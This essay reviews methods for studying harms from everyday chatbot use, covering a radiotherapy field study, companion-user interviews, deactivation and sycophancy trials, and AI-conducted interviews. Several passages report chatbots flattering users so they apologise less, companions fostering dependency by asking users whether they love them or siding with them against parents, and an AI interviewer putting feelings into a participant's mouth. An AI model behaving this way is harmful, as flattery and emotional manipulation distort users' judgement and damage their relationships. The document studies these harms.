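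Six half-hour calls to each of 30 people take 90 hours, enough to interview 90 different people for an hour each. If the harm already exists and affects 1 per cent of users, the 90 interviews have a 60 per cent chance of including someone affected, compared with 26 per cent for the group of 30. Following a small group therefore makes most sense for harms that develop slowly and are fairly common. Repeated questions can also change what they are meant to record, since a woman asked to describe her evenings every month may start talking to her partner again. The people who become most withdrawn may also stop answering, so researchers should follow up missed calls instead of treating them as ordinary dropouts.

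Teams can use incoming data to decide when to call people, instead of following a fixed schedule. In a blood pressure trial that Kanyike and colleagues describe, weekly figures showed that one site was enrolling too few patients. The reason wasn't clear from the figures, but staff there described a shortage of workers and uneven workloads among the pharmacists. A chatbot company could similarly arrange a call when a consenting user's time in the app doubles, long before that user would think of complaining.

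## Field studies and interviews with people who live with AI

Few researchers have studied AI users in their own surroundings, the way outbreak teams study villagers. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues came closest in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), where they followed cancer specialists through their first year of routine work with an AI planning tool.

### A year with a radiotherapy planning tool

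Radiotherapy uses radiation to kill tumours, and a treatment plan sets how much reaches the tumour and nearby healthy organs. An oncologist directs the patient's care, a medical physicist fine-tunes the machines, and a dosimetrist designs the plan. The tool, which the researchers call RadPlan, is a commercial product that drafts a plan for these specialists to review and adjust. The study took place in a hospital system with five sites in North America.

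Getting access took a long time. Many of the specialists expected AI to sideline or replace them, and at first they saw the researchers as representatives of AI. The team won their trust by spending months advising on AI projects without asking for anything in return. Forty-two people took part: 15 oncologists, 12 physicists, seven dosimetrists and eight administrators. The researchers logged how staff used RadPlan and ran 52 think-aloud sessions, in which people explain what they are doing as they work. They also held 24 interviews at three stages of the year, and five workshops between months two and eleven. At the workshops, participants drew stick-figure comics about their work with RadPlan, which helped some of them express things they found hard to put into words.

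The first signs were small changes in working habits. At the first workshop, in month two, a few people mentioned "shortcuts creeping in". One dosimetrist, who had normally drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's version because it looked good enough. By about the third month, people also said they were losing their feel for the work. An oncologist with 16 years' experience said that his intuition was "rusting" and that he sensed less often when a plan was bad.

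The hospital's metrics showed none of this. Planning was 15 per cent faster, the plans were slightly better, and staff reported more confidence. The dosimetrist's plans were still acceptable and led to no errors. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good.

From about month six, the concerns became more specific. By month nine, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. At one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without RadPlan, and they managed it, but more slowly than they used to. During an argument about whether staff needed time for manual practice, participants described near-misses they had never connected with fading skills. A hospital's incident reports might include such near-misses without revealing the connection.

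Worries about identity became prominent between months eight and eleven. Early in the year, staff called RadPlan a "teammate" or an "assistant". Later, some feared becoming "button-pushers" or "AI babysitters" who kept their jobs but lost the skilled part of the work. A minority found ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without the AI, and another ran a weekly bet on what RadPlan would propose, with a free coffee for the closest guess.

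The evidence is strongest for the change in habits, because the researchers saw some of it themselves. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. The exercise without RadPlan was informal, and the paper doesn't report the times or any earlier measurements to compare them with. The study had no comparison hospital, and it ended too soon to show whether a few weeks of practice would restore the skill. Interviewers asked how "sharp" people's intuition felt and whether they did anything to keep their skills from rusting, which may have suggested the answer. Some participants also had a reason to stress the value of human skill, since one team used records of the AI's mistakes to fend off a staff cut. The researchers found no harm to any patient.

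The researchers also changed RadPlan during the study, adding a display after the early complaints that showed who had changed earlier plans, when and why. Clinicians had used it for several weeks by the third workshop (month six in the paper's main text, month five in its appendix). Some said that seeing colleagues overrule the AI kept their own skills sharp. The loss of skill might therefore have been worse without the display, although a year of workshops on the subject could also have made people more likely to notice the loss.

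The earliest sign of lost skill would have been easy to count, because planning software could record how many alternatives a dosimetrist tries or how quickly a doctor approves a plan, but the hospital was looking at speed and quality. One oncologist now reviews a case without AI after three instant approvals in a row. A hospital pharmacy could record how long the pharmacist looks at each warning before accepting it. A quick approval may just mean an easy case, so a run of them would be a reason to test someone, not proof of lost skill. Giving staff a short timed test before the tool is introduced, and repeating it every few months, would provide the comparison that the radiotherapy study lacked.

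### What people say about AI and how they use it

Observation also matters because people can sincerely misdescribe how they use AI. Gulay, Picco and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions*, held three two-hour workshops with 22 qualitative researchers between March and May 2025. Each participant spent about 35 minutes using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Perplexity to analyse invented interview transcripts. They then chose pictures to represent AI and discussed it as a group.

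Many participants described AI as a tool, but their chat logs often looked more like conversations with a colleague. One compared AI to a car that they were driving, yet had told the chatbot "Excellent work!" Another described prompting as a skill like riding a bike, then asked the chatbot how a different theoretical approach would change the analysis. Participants used real products, but the researchers set the task and watched a single session. Praise for a chatbot may also be habit, so this is weak evidence of a relationship and no evidence of harm. The findings better support comparing interviews with records of use. The woman who talks to a chatbot every evening might honestly call it a toy, even if her messages show that she confides in it.

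Johnson, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *From Chaos to Innovation*, observed attachment develop over four weeks as nine families used a group chat with "Nova", a supposed AI assistant for family wellbeing. Three hidden researchers wrote Nova's replies. One put the family's question to ChatGPT or Gemini, the second edited the answer, and the third adapted it to what the team knew about the family. By the end of the second week, parents were joking with Nova, giving it a gender and asking it about itself. When the team replaced these researchers in week four, participants noticed and were concerned.

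The families reported progress towards goals such as spending more time together. They credited the weekly reflection, the "AI" and short talks with human supporters, but the study can't separate the effects of the three. All the families had household incomes above $125,000, and only the parents took part. The researchers were also developing the product and expected attachment to have business value, so they were not mainly looking for harm. They do warn that similar bonds could lead to dependency in other settings. Companies that wait for complaints should be worried that eight of the nine families never asked for human help unprompted, even though families accepted it seven of the nine times Nova offered it.

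Other researchers ask about products that people can only imagine. For *Futuring Social Assemblages*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with 24 online graduate students in computer science. In the first phase, 12 of them discussed how AI might help them make connections online. The researchers used these ideas and earlier research to create 15 storyboards. They then showed the storyboards to 18 students, six of whom had taken part in the first phase.

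The students feared that AI help would make friendships less authentic and deepen the isolation it was supposed to relieve. They also worried about losing their social judgement, and about people who are involved without choosing to be, such as someone who doesn't know that an email they received was written by AI. These are predicted harms, since nobody in the study had lived with the imagined products. But the storyboards could be a good source of interview questions for people who live with similar products now.

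### Living with an AI companion

Interviews with companion users concern released products, although researchers usually hear about the relationship afterwards instead of observing it. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had formed a romantic relationship with an AI. Some used companion apps such as Replika, and others general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ten relationships were continuing and six had ended. After an interview of about an hour, participants could spend a week reviewing their chats and choosing screenshots of important moments. Twelve did so, and one shared a full log instead.

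The screenshots reduce reliance on participants' memories because they preserve what the user and the chatbot wrote at the time. But participants chose which ones to share, and a chat can't show what was happening to the user's friendships.

Participants said their relationships with AI companions improved their wellbeing, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. They also said these relationships felt like a drug they could not quit, and that they had become less interested in human partners. Four of the 16 participants suggested that their companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife.

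*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) appears to draw on the same participants, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it adds detail about what the chatbots wrote. One woman's companion repeatedly asked her whether she really loved him. When another woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion replied that they might not understand how much it meant to her. A developer could look for such messages and change them, but would find it hard to act on a general finding that some users feel dependent.

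Other interviews also found both benefits and harms. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 50-year-old woman said that Replika had helped her build the self-respect she had struggled to find in her real-life relationship. About a third of the users in that study reported negative consequences, including shame about their relationship with the chatbot. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in AI romances, argues that an AI system intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, good or bad. If so, an average effect near zero could conceal serious harm to some people. Interviews alone can't show whether the AI intensified users' feelings or whether they would have felt the same without it, so researchers also run randomised trials on loneliness.

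Recruitment is a common weakness in these studies. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) acknowledges that its sample from Reddit communities probably over-represents English speakers already invested in AI companions and comfortable discussing them in public. Chen and Hiniker also recruited on Reddit and Discord, although they included people who had stopped using companions. People who use a companion in secret are unlikely to answer a recruitment post on either platform.

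### What partners, parents and friends can see

Secrecy also limits what other people can report. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) describes a woman who first asked a chatbot for workout advice and later discussed her unhappy marriage with it. She bought rings and held a wedding ceremony with her AI partner, but avoided wearing her ring when her husband was home. If a researcher had interviewed him, he might have described growing distance from his wife without knowing about the chatbot.

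In other cases, relatives notice what the user does not. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 written reports that a support group collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95, and people around a user, mostly close relatives and partners, wrote the other 90. Going by the published percentages for both counts, 76 of the second-hand reports mentioned isolation, compared with 29 of those from users, and 43 mentioned the breakdown of a relationship, compared with 18 from users. Four second-hand reports described a suicide, which only other people can report.

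The gap doesn't prove that users overlook their own isolation, because the study did not pair users with their own relatives, and relatives may write mainly about the most severe cases. The relatives' form also asked directly whether the person had become isolated. Clinicians coded the reports in pairs, but their kappa was only 0.52 for the presence of delusions, and they could not verify any diagnosis. Morrin and colleagues treat the reports as early signals and make no claim about prevalence or cause. The reports are valuable as signals because a company that listens only to its account holders would miss nearly half of them.

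Outsiders' reports are also limited to what they can see. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared Reddit posts by parents and teenagers and found that the two groups described young people's companion use differently. A parent may notice restricted sleep or a subscription charge but sees no sign when a teenager vents to a chatbot about a fight with a friend. For the main study in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), researchers interviewed eight parents and 13 child psychology experts. Such interviews are useful for learning what parents fear and which safeguards they want, but they provide poor evidence of what their children are doing.

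A chatbot can also affect people who never use it. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026), which draws on public posts and advice columns, describes people who discovered that a partner had used AI to write affectionate messages. Some were reassured by their partner's effort to find the right words, and others felt betrayed. The sender might have rated the chatbot highly in either case.

Of the main studies, only the radiotherapy one involved watching people use a released product in their ordinary setting:

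| Study | Participants and length | Product | What researchers saw for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsan and colleagues | 42 hospital staff, 12 months | Released | Staff at work, usage logs |
| Gulay and colleagues | 22 researchers, one two-hour workshop each | Released, with a set task | One session and its chat logs |
| Johnson and colleagues | Nine families, four weeks | Simulated by hidden researchers | Family group chats |
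| Wang and colleagues | 24 students, three phases | Imagined | Reactions to storyboards |
| Chen and Hiniker | 16 young adults, an interview and an optional week | Released | Chats that participants chose to share |
| Morrin and colleagues | 185 reports, about six months | Released | Written accounts only |

### When users value what others call harm

Many companion users would object to the idea that their relationships need checking for harm. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined 1,506 posts in an online community for people with AI partners. About 71 per cent mentioned no harm, and 9.5 per cent described emotional dependency or addiction. Members of such a community are likely to praise AI partners, and they may leave harms out of their posts. Even so, a researcher who labels every evening with a chatbot as "withdrawal" may be imposing a personal view of how people should live.

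The objection is strongest where the label depends on the researcher's values. Chen and Hiniker found that AI relationships raised people's expectations of future partners. They count this as helpful when it gave someone the confidence to wait for a person who would treat them well, and as harmful when the expectations became unrealistic. A friend and a parent might disagree about which had happened. Broad labels are also a problem. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), the most common relational harm was "negative emotions", and in some cases users were upset because the chatbot had been less attentive than they expected. Such disappointment is a setback in someone's life only if it lasts or changes something else.

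But people can value a relationship and still be worse off by their own standards. Chen and Hiniker's participants themselves made the comparison with a drug. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that people who thought their AI companion was harming them were often reluctant to delete it, even when they believed they might need to. Delusions are a harder case, because a person who has lost touch with reality may be the last to notice a problem. That is a reason to listen to relatives in such cases, but it doesn't justify overruling every contented user.

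Interviewers can avoid some of these disputes by asking what the person wants from friends and partners, and whether they have more or less of it than before. They should record benefits and losses separately, because a single score would hide the fact that someone sleeps better but has stopped seeing friends. They also need to record who was harmed. If the woman with the chatbot is happier and her partner is lonely, the partner has suffered a setback, and a researcher can report it without claiming that the woman has suffered one too.

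### Why researchers do so little of this work

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked how often respondents did research with people, including surveys, experiments, interviews and fieldwork, and how much they would like to do. Respondents wanted to do more than they did, in every discipline compared and for every type of study. They were more interested in field studies than in laboratory studies.

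Lack of time was the biggest obstacle, rated 2.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 4, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee had to abandon a neuroscience study that would have cost about $300,000, while another estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000. That contrast exaggerates the cost of interviews. Chen and Hiniker probably paid participants less than $1,000 in total, although this leaves out months of the researchers' time. Fieldwork takes longer, and one interviewee thought it might take ten times as long and produce a smaller study. This is plausible, given that months of unpaid advice preceded the radiotherapy study.

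Technical researchers, who mostly work on the AI systems themselves, valued studies of people less than researchers who study AI's social effects did. The survey described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be for each. For serious, current risks, the social researchers rated studies of people 0.74 points more useful than alternatives such as automated tests. This preference was 0.32 points weaker among technical researchers, and 0.38 points weaker for risks that respondents considered less serious, which included the erosion of skills. Together, these estimates suggest that technical researchers saw almost no advantage in studying people to understand skill loss (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.38 = 0.04). The radiotherapy study is a good argument against that view, because an automated test of RadPlan would have measured its plans but not the dosimetrist's habits.

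Some of the reluctance to run human studies is well founded. Interviewees criticised existing studies for weak designs and vague measures of concepts such as trust, and noted that models change too often for researchers to test every version with people. Some of the reluctance had more to do with status. One junior researcher feared that colleagues in a theoretical group would dismiss human studies as "woman" research, and several described supervisors who discouraged such work. Universities have a formal ethics review, which charities and companies often lack, but they rarely have access to a company's users.

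Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from one conference, and their interviewees were probably already interested in human research, so the field as a whole may value such research less. All of them do human research, but they also warn against "human-washing", or including people superficially to make a study look valid. A developer could do this by adding a dozen interviews to a safety report without explaining how it chose the people or what it would have changed if they had described harm.

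## Experiments and surveys as checks on what people report

Suppose the woman who talks to a chatbot every evening tells an interviewer that it has come between her and her partner. She may be right, or she may have turned to the chatbot because she was already lonely, or depression may have led her both to avoid her partner and to stay up with the app. Her account could sound much the same in all three cases, and interviewing more users of the same chatbot won't solve this attribution problem.

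It helps to separate three questions: whether her relationship changed, whether the chatbot contributed, and, if so, which feature of it was responsible. Comparing her life before and after can answer the first. To answer the second, researchers need to know what would have happened without the chatbot. They usually estimate this with a randomised trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that, on average, the groups differ only in what the researchers gave them. To identify the feature responsible, researchers can compare versions of a chatbot that differ only in that feature.

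### Taking AI away from people who use it

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether everyday AI use contributes to loneliness, reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

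Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores differ). The two-week group also scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on how often they had contact with people in person, and 0.10 higher on how supported they felt. Their mood and general well-being did not measurably change. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a final survey.

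An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the other group about 53 per cent of the time. The same average could result if everyone became slightly less lonely, or if one person in ten improved by a full standard deviation while the rest stayed the same. Interviews would be a good way to look for that one person in ten.

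Most of these people did not use ChatGPT for company. About 84 per cent used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would be unlikely to tell an interviewer that it had affected their friendships. The written answers at the end of the two weeks suggest how it might, since in 7.7 per cent of them participants said they had turned to other people for help or contact they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. Overall, 41.5 per cent of answers described better social contact, 42.3 per cent little or no change, and 8.8 per cent worse or mixed results. Zhao and colleagues report these answers only for the two-week group, so we don't know how many people would have described an improvement anyway.

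The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus, which may have biased their answers. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably lacks the people most attached to it. In the two-week group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the other group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but the adjustment cannot fully make up for the missing answers.

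People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from giving it up, while their daily minutes of use made no difference. Researchers who interview only the heaviest daily users could therefore miss some of the people most affected.

### Giving people a chatbot

Trials that give people a chatbot have had less consistent results. One study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companion apps relieved loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. However, a trial of this size could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.10.

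In a larger trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

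On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or the time of year could have caused these changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after allowing for their scores at the start. Although the trial was randomised, it provides no better evidence than a survey that heavy use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to talk, from an average of one minute a day to nearly 28. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked for longer as a result.

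The random assignment does allow conclusions about voice and topic, and those differences were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the coefficient was 0.03 for personal topics compared with a free choice, and −0.04 for the neutral voice compared with text.

### Testing one feature at a time

Other trials have tested particular kinds of chatbot behaviour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied relationship-seeking, which includes joking, simulating emotion, claiming to have lived experiences and showing an interest in the user's life. They adjusted a language model's internal computations to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

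People who talked to the warmer versions were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the warmest version put some people off. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Twenty-three per cent of participants grew sadder at parting while coming to like the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one.

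Using warmer chatbots for a month had no detectable effect on health. The difference in social health, a score that combines loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). That makes a large average effect unlikely, at least within four weeks. But the comparison was with colder chatbots, so the result doesn't show how using a warm chatbot compares with using none.

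Flattery has clearer effects on how people treat one another. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in the two experiments with imaginary conflicts. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75 per cent of letters written after disapproving replies contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent after flattering ones.

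The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery hardening people's stance and how much from criticism softening it. The researchers measured intentions straight after the exchange and did not follow up to see whether anyone apologised.

Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". If the woman in our example had asked a chatbot about a quarrel and come away sure that her partner was to blame, she might tell an interviewer that it had given her balanced advice. Interviews are a poor way to detect this harm because the person affected is likely to experience it as help.

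Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included a neutral chatbot and followed people for longer. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. People given the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-life social contacts at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among those given the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. Because the comparison was with a neutral chatbot, the lower satisfaction is evidence against flattery rather than against chatbots in general. The researchers chose topics on which bad advice would matter, such as ending a friendship, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

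### What repeated surveys add

Trials last weeks, but the woman in our example withdrew over six months. Surveys can follow people for longer, though without random assignment. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, they surveyed participants four times, which let them check whether loneliness or chatbot use tended to rise first.

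The result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both directions are plausible, and the researchers urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. A company that used only one of these measures could have confidently drawn either conclusion, depending on which measure it chose.

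Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those with less personal contact had lower well-being. This could mean that chatbots displace human company or that isolated people turn to chatbots, and the study can't separate the two because the researchers measured all three factors at the same follow-up. They also can't know how life had changed for the 63 per cent of the original sample they didn't reach again.

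Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. Their low well-being may have come before they used the companions.

### What a fixed question misses

Survey results depend heavily on wording, as estimates of how many American teenagers rely on AI socially show. Ibrahim and colleagues cite 12 per cent, for those who turn to chatbots for personal support. Cheng and colleagues cite about a third, for those who have serious conversations with AI instead of people, and Zhang and colleagues cite about three-quarters, for those who have ever used an AI companion. All three figures could be accurate, but none of them measures the prevalence of harm.

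Fixed answers can also force people to simplify. In their first survey, Zhang and colleagues asked users to choose companionship, productivity, entertainment or curiosity as their main reason for using chatbots. The replies showed that these uses often overlapped, so in the second survey people rated each one separately. This improved the question but made the two surveys harder to compare. But both times, they had also asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Of the 331 people who still used chatbots, 173 mentioned companionship in their descriptions in the first survey and 217 in the second.

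A survey question about "AI companions" would miss many of the people who get emotional support from AI. In the survey that preceded their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that 33 per cent of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship. Shi, Fang and colleagues argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) that this support often begins by accident, for example when someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who caused it, and receives sympathy.

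Shi and colleagues also report a result from the MIT and OpenAI trial that its main questionnaires did not capture. At the start and end of the trial, researchers asked participants whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a person or an AI. Among those assigned personal topics, preference for people fell by 10.3 per cent and preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Yet this group scored slightly lower on emotional dependence than participants who could choose their topics. They may have come to prefer confiding in the chatbot without feeling distressed when it was unavailable. Whom people choose to confide in may matter more for their relationships than their dependence score.

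National surveys provide a comparison population, which interviews and company records lack. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) use a survey of 1,163 Americans, 57 per cent of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. They compare studying AI's health effects from company data alone to studying smoking only among people who buy cigarettes.

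### Making interviews better evidence of cause

Qualitative work can support a causal claim about a particular person, which the average effect in a trial cannot do. Bo and colleagues surveyed and interviewed researchers, who valued qualitative and mixed methods for explaining how harms arise.

A timeline is the simplest check. The interviewer asks when each change began and ties it to events with known dates, such as a birthday or a new job. If a woman stopped confiding in her partner in March and installed a chatbot in May, the chatbot didn't start the withdrawal, though it may have prolonged it.

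The interviewer should also list rival explanations beforehand and work out what each would predict. If pressure at work explains her withdrawal, she has probably become distant from her friends too, and may have opened up again on holiday. If the chatbot explains it, she might have talked to her partner more during a week when the service was down. Evidence is useful to the extent that one explanation predicts it better than another:

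$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the chatbot contributed})}{P(\text{evidence if it did not})}$$

Suppose the interviewer starts with even odds that the chatbot contributed (all numbers here are invented). A recovery during the outage might have a 60 per cent chance if the chatbot had contributed and a 20 per cent chance if it had not. Seeing that recovery would raise the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Her partner might have a 70 per cent chance of blaming the chatbot if it had contributed and a 50 per cent chance if it had not, since a hurt partner may blame it anyway. His or her opinion alone would raise the probability from 50 to only 58 per cent.

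A second person's account is more useful when it adds facts. An interviewer could ask a participant's partner separately what the couple's evenings were like last winter and when they changed, before a chatbot is mentioned. If the participant and partner independently date the change to the same month, it probably happened, but they may share a mistaken idea of the cause.

### The Qualitative Impact Protocol

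The Qualitative Impact Protocol, or QuIP, builds some of these precautions into the interview. James Copestake and colleagues at the University of Bath developed it to evaluate development aid, where people may credit a charity with improvements because they know it is paying for the interview. QuIP interviewers therefore ask what has changed in each part of a person's life over a set period, and why, before they mention the project under evaluation. Ideally, the interviewers don't know which project it is. Analysts then code each causal claim as a link between a cause and a change. They sort the claims by whether they name the project, describe one of its intended effects without naming it, or concern unrelated causes.

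Experiments can suggest what analysts should look for in interviews. A chatbot user might say she no longer rings her sister about problems because by evening she has "already talked it through". She doesn't mention the chatbot, but she is describing one way it could displace a conversation. In an experiment that supports this mechanism, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough after one conversation with a flattering chatbot.

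An interview in this style might run as follows:

1. Tell me about yesterday evening. Whom did you talk to, and about what?
2. Think back to the same time last year. What were your evenings like then?
3. What has changed, for better or worse, between you and the people close to you? When did you first notice?
4. What do you think led to each change? Did anything else play a part?
5. Have things changed in the same way with friends or at work?
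6. When something upsets you now, where do you turn first? Where did you turn a year ago?
7. Which apps or services have become part of your day, and when did you start using them?
8. You mentioned (or I understand that you use) this chatbot. Has it made any difference to the changes you described, good or bad?
9. What exactly did it do or write that made a difference? Could you show me an example?
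10. Was there a time when you stopped or couldn't use it? What happened then?

The analyst should record whether the chatbot came up before question 8, since an unprompted mention is better evidence than agreement with a suggestion. But people who answer an advertisement for chatbot users already know what the study is about. Researchers can instead invite people to a study of "daily life and technology", promise to explain the specific interest at the end, and let them withdraw their answers then. Even so, QuIP will miss a harm like flattery when users don't connect the chatbot's advice with how they treated someone afterwards.

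### Where interviews, surveys and trials agree and clash

All three methods suggest that people can grow attached to a chatbot without lasting benefit. Chen and Hiniker's interviewees compared their AI relationships to a drug, and in Kirk and colleagues' trial, some people grew sadder about parting from a chatbot even as they liked it less. The studies also agree fairly well that AI can compete with other people as a confidant. After three weeks in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the flattering chatbot as from friends and family.

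The methods give the most conflicting results on benefits. Many companion users tell interviewers that the relationship improved their well-being, but Kirk and colleagues found no such improvement from warmer chatbots. Both findings could be right, because the interviewees had chosen a companion and often kept it for months, while the trial assigned a chatbot to a cross-section of adults for a few minutes a day. People may also credit a companion with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

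Results on time spent with other people also differ. Zhao and colleagues found that people spent more time with others when they gave up AI, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that a chatbot's flattery made no difference. These results are compatible because Zhao's trial removed every AI assistant, while Ibrahim's changed a chatbot's manner. If both hold up, making a chatbot less flattering could improve how people feel about their friends without leading them to see those friends more often.

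None of these trials kept people on their assigned chatbot, or off AI, for more than four weeks, and their outcomes came mainly from users. None asked users' partners whether they had noticed a change. A longer trial could survey both members of a couple and interview couples whose answers differ, which would help show whether a user's partner can be worse off while the user feels fine.

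## Interviews conducted and coded by AI

A trial that interviewed each partner in 1,000 couples for an hour would need 2,000 hours of interviewing, plus time to read the transcripts. Some universities and companies now use language models to ask the questions, and often to code the answers too, so a study can include tens of thousands of people instead of a few dozen.

### How an AI-run interview works

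The researcher prepares a topic guide with the main questions and rules, such as asking one thing at a time and not leading the participant. The participant then opens a chat or voice window. After each answer, the model uses the guide and the conversation so far to choose whether to ask a follow-up or the next main question.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, divide the interviewer's work among three components. The first checks whether the participant has already answered an upcoming question, so that the software can skip it. The second rewords questions to fit earlier answers, and the third writes follow-ups. If a woman said she had spent her evenings with a chatbot "since the winter", the third might write a follow-up about what changed that winter. A cap on follow-ups limits the interview to 44 questions. A model can also code answers during the interview.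 *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) gives the example of identifying a person's well-being from an open answer and adapting later questions to it.

Afterwards, the software saves the transcript, a model labels it, and researchers ideally check at least a sample of the labels.

*Interview with Claude* (2025), an anonymous transcript posted online, is an example of such a conversation. It is unverified, but its questions match those in a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The participant, a visual-effects artist, described starting a job on a home computer while on a flight but forgot to mention AI. When the interviewer asked what part AI had played, the artist explained its role.

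The software did less well when the artist described a harm. The small jobs that used to pay the bills had stopped coming because clients now used AI, and the artist was leaving the trade. A human interviewer looking for harm would probably have asked when the work began to decline and how the artist was managing. The software asked why being replaced felt wrong "beyond just the immediate financial impact". It later told the artist that it heard "grief" in an answer, though the artist had not used that word. A coder who didn't separate the two speakers could record the software's interpretation as the artist's feeling.

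### What gets cheaper and what doesn't

Using AI to conduct interviews mainly saves interviewers' time. In Guven and colleagues' chat interviews, human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read an answer and write the next question, while the AI took 3. Typed interviews also need no transcription or appointments.

Recruitment still takes time and money. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), a study of German views on migration, had to add a second survey panel because the first supplied people too slowly. The researchers also tested the software by having assistants pose as difficult respondents. When they tried replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, the interviews lost focus and ran too long, so the researchers went back to GPT-4o. Each change of model may therefore require more testing.

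Consent is more complicated when the interviewer belongs to the company being discussed. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic may combine a person's answers with summaries of their Claude usage, and its safety staff may review sessions flagged under its usage policy. Someone who has broken that policy has a good reason not to mention it. In the anonymous transcript, the interviewer began by asking the participant not to share health details, though the artist still talked about having ADHD. The request protects privacy, but it would be a poor way to start a study of harm.

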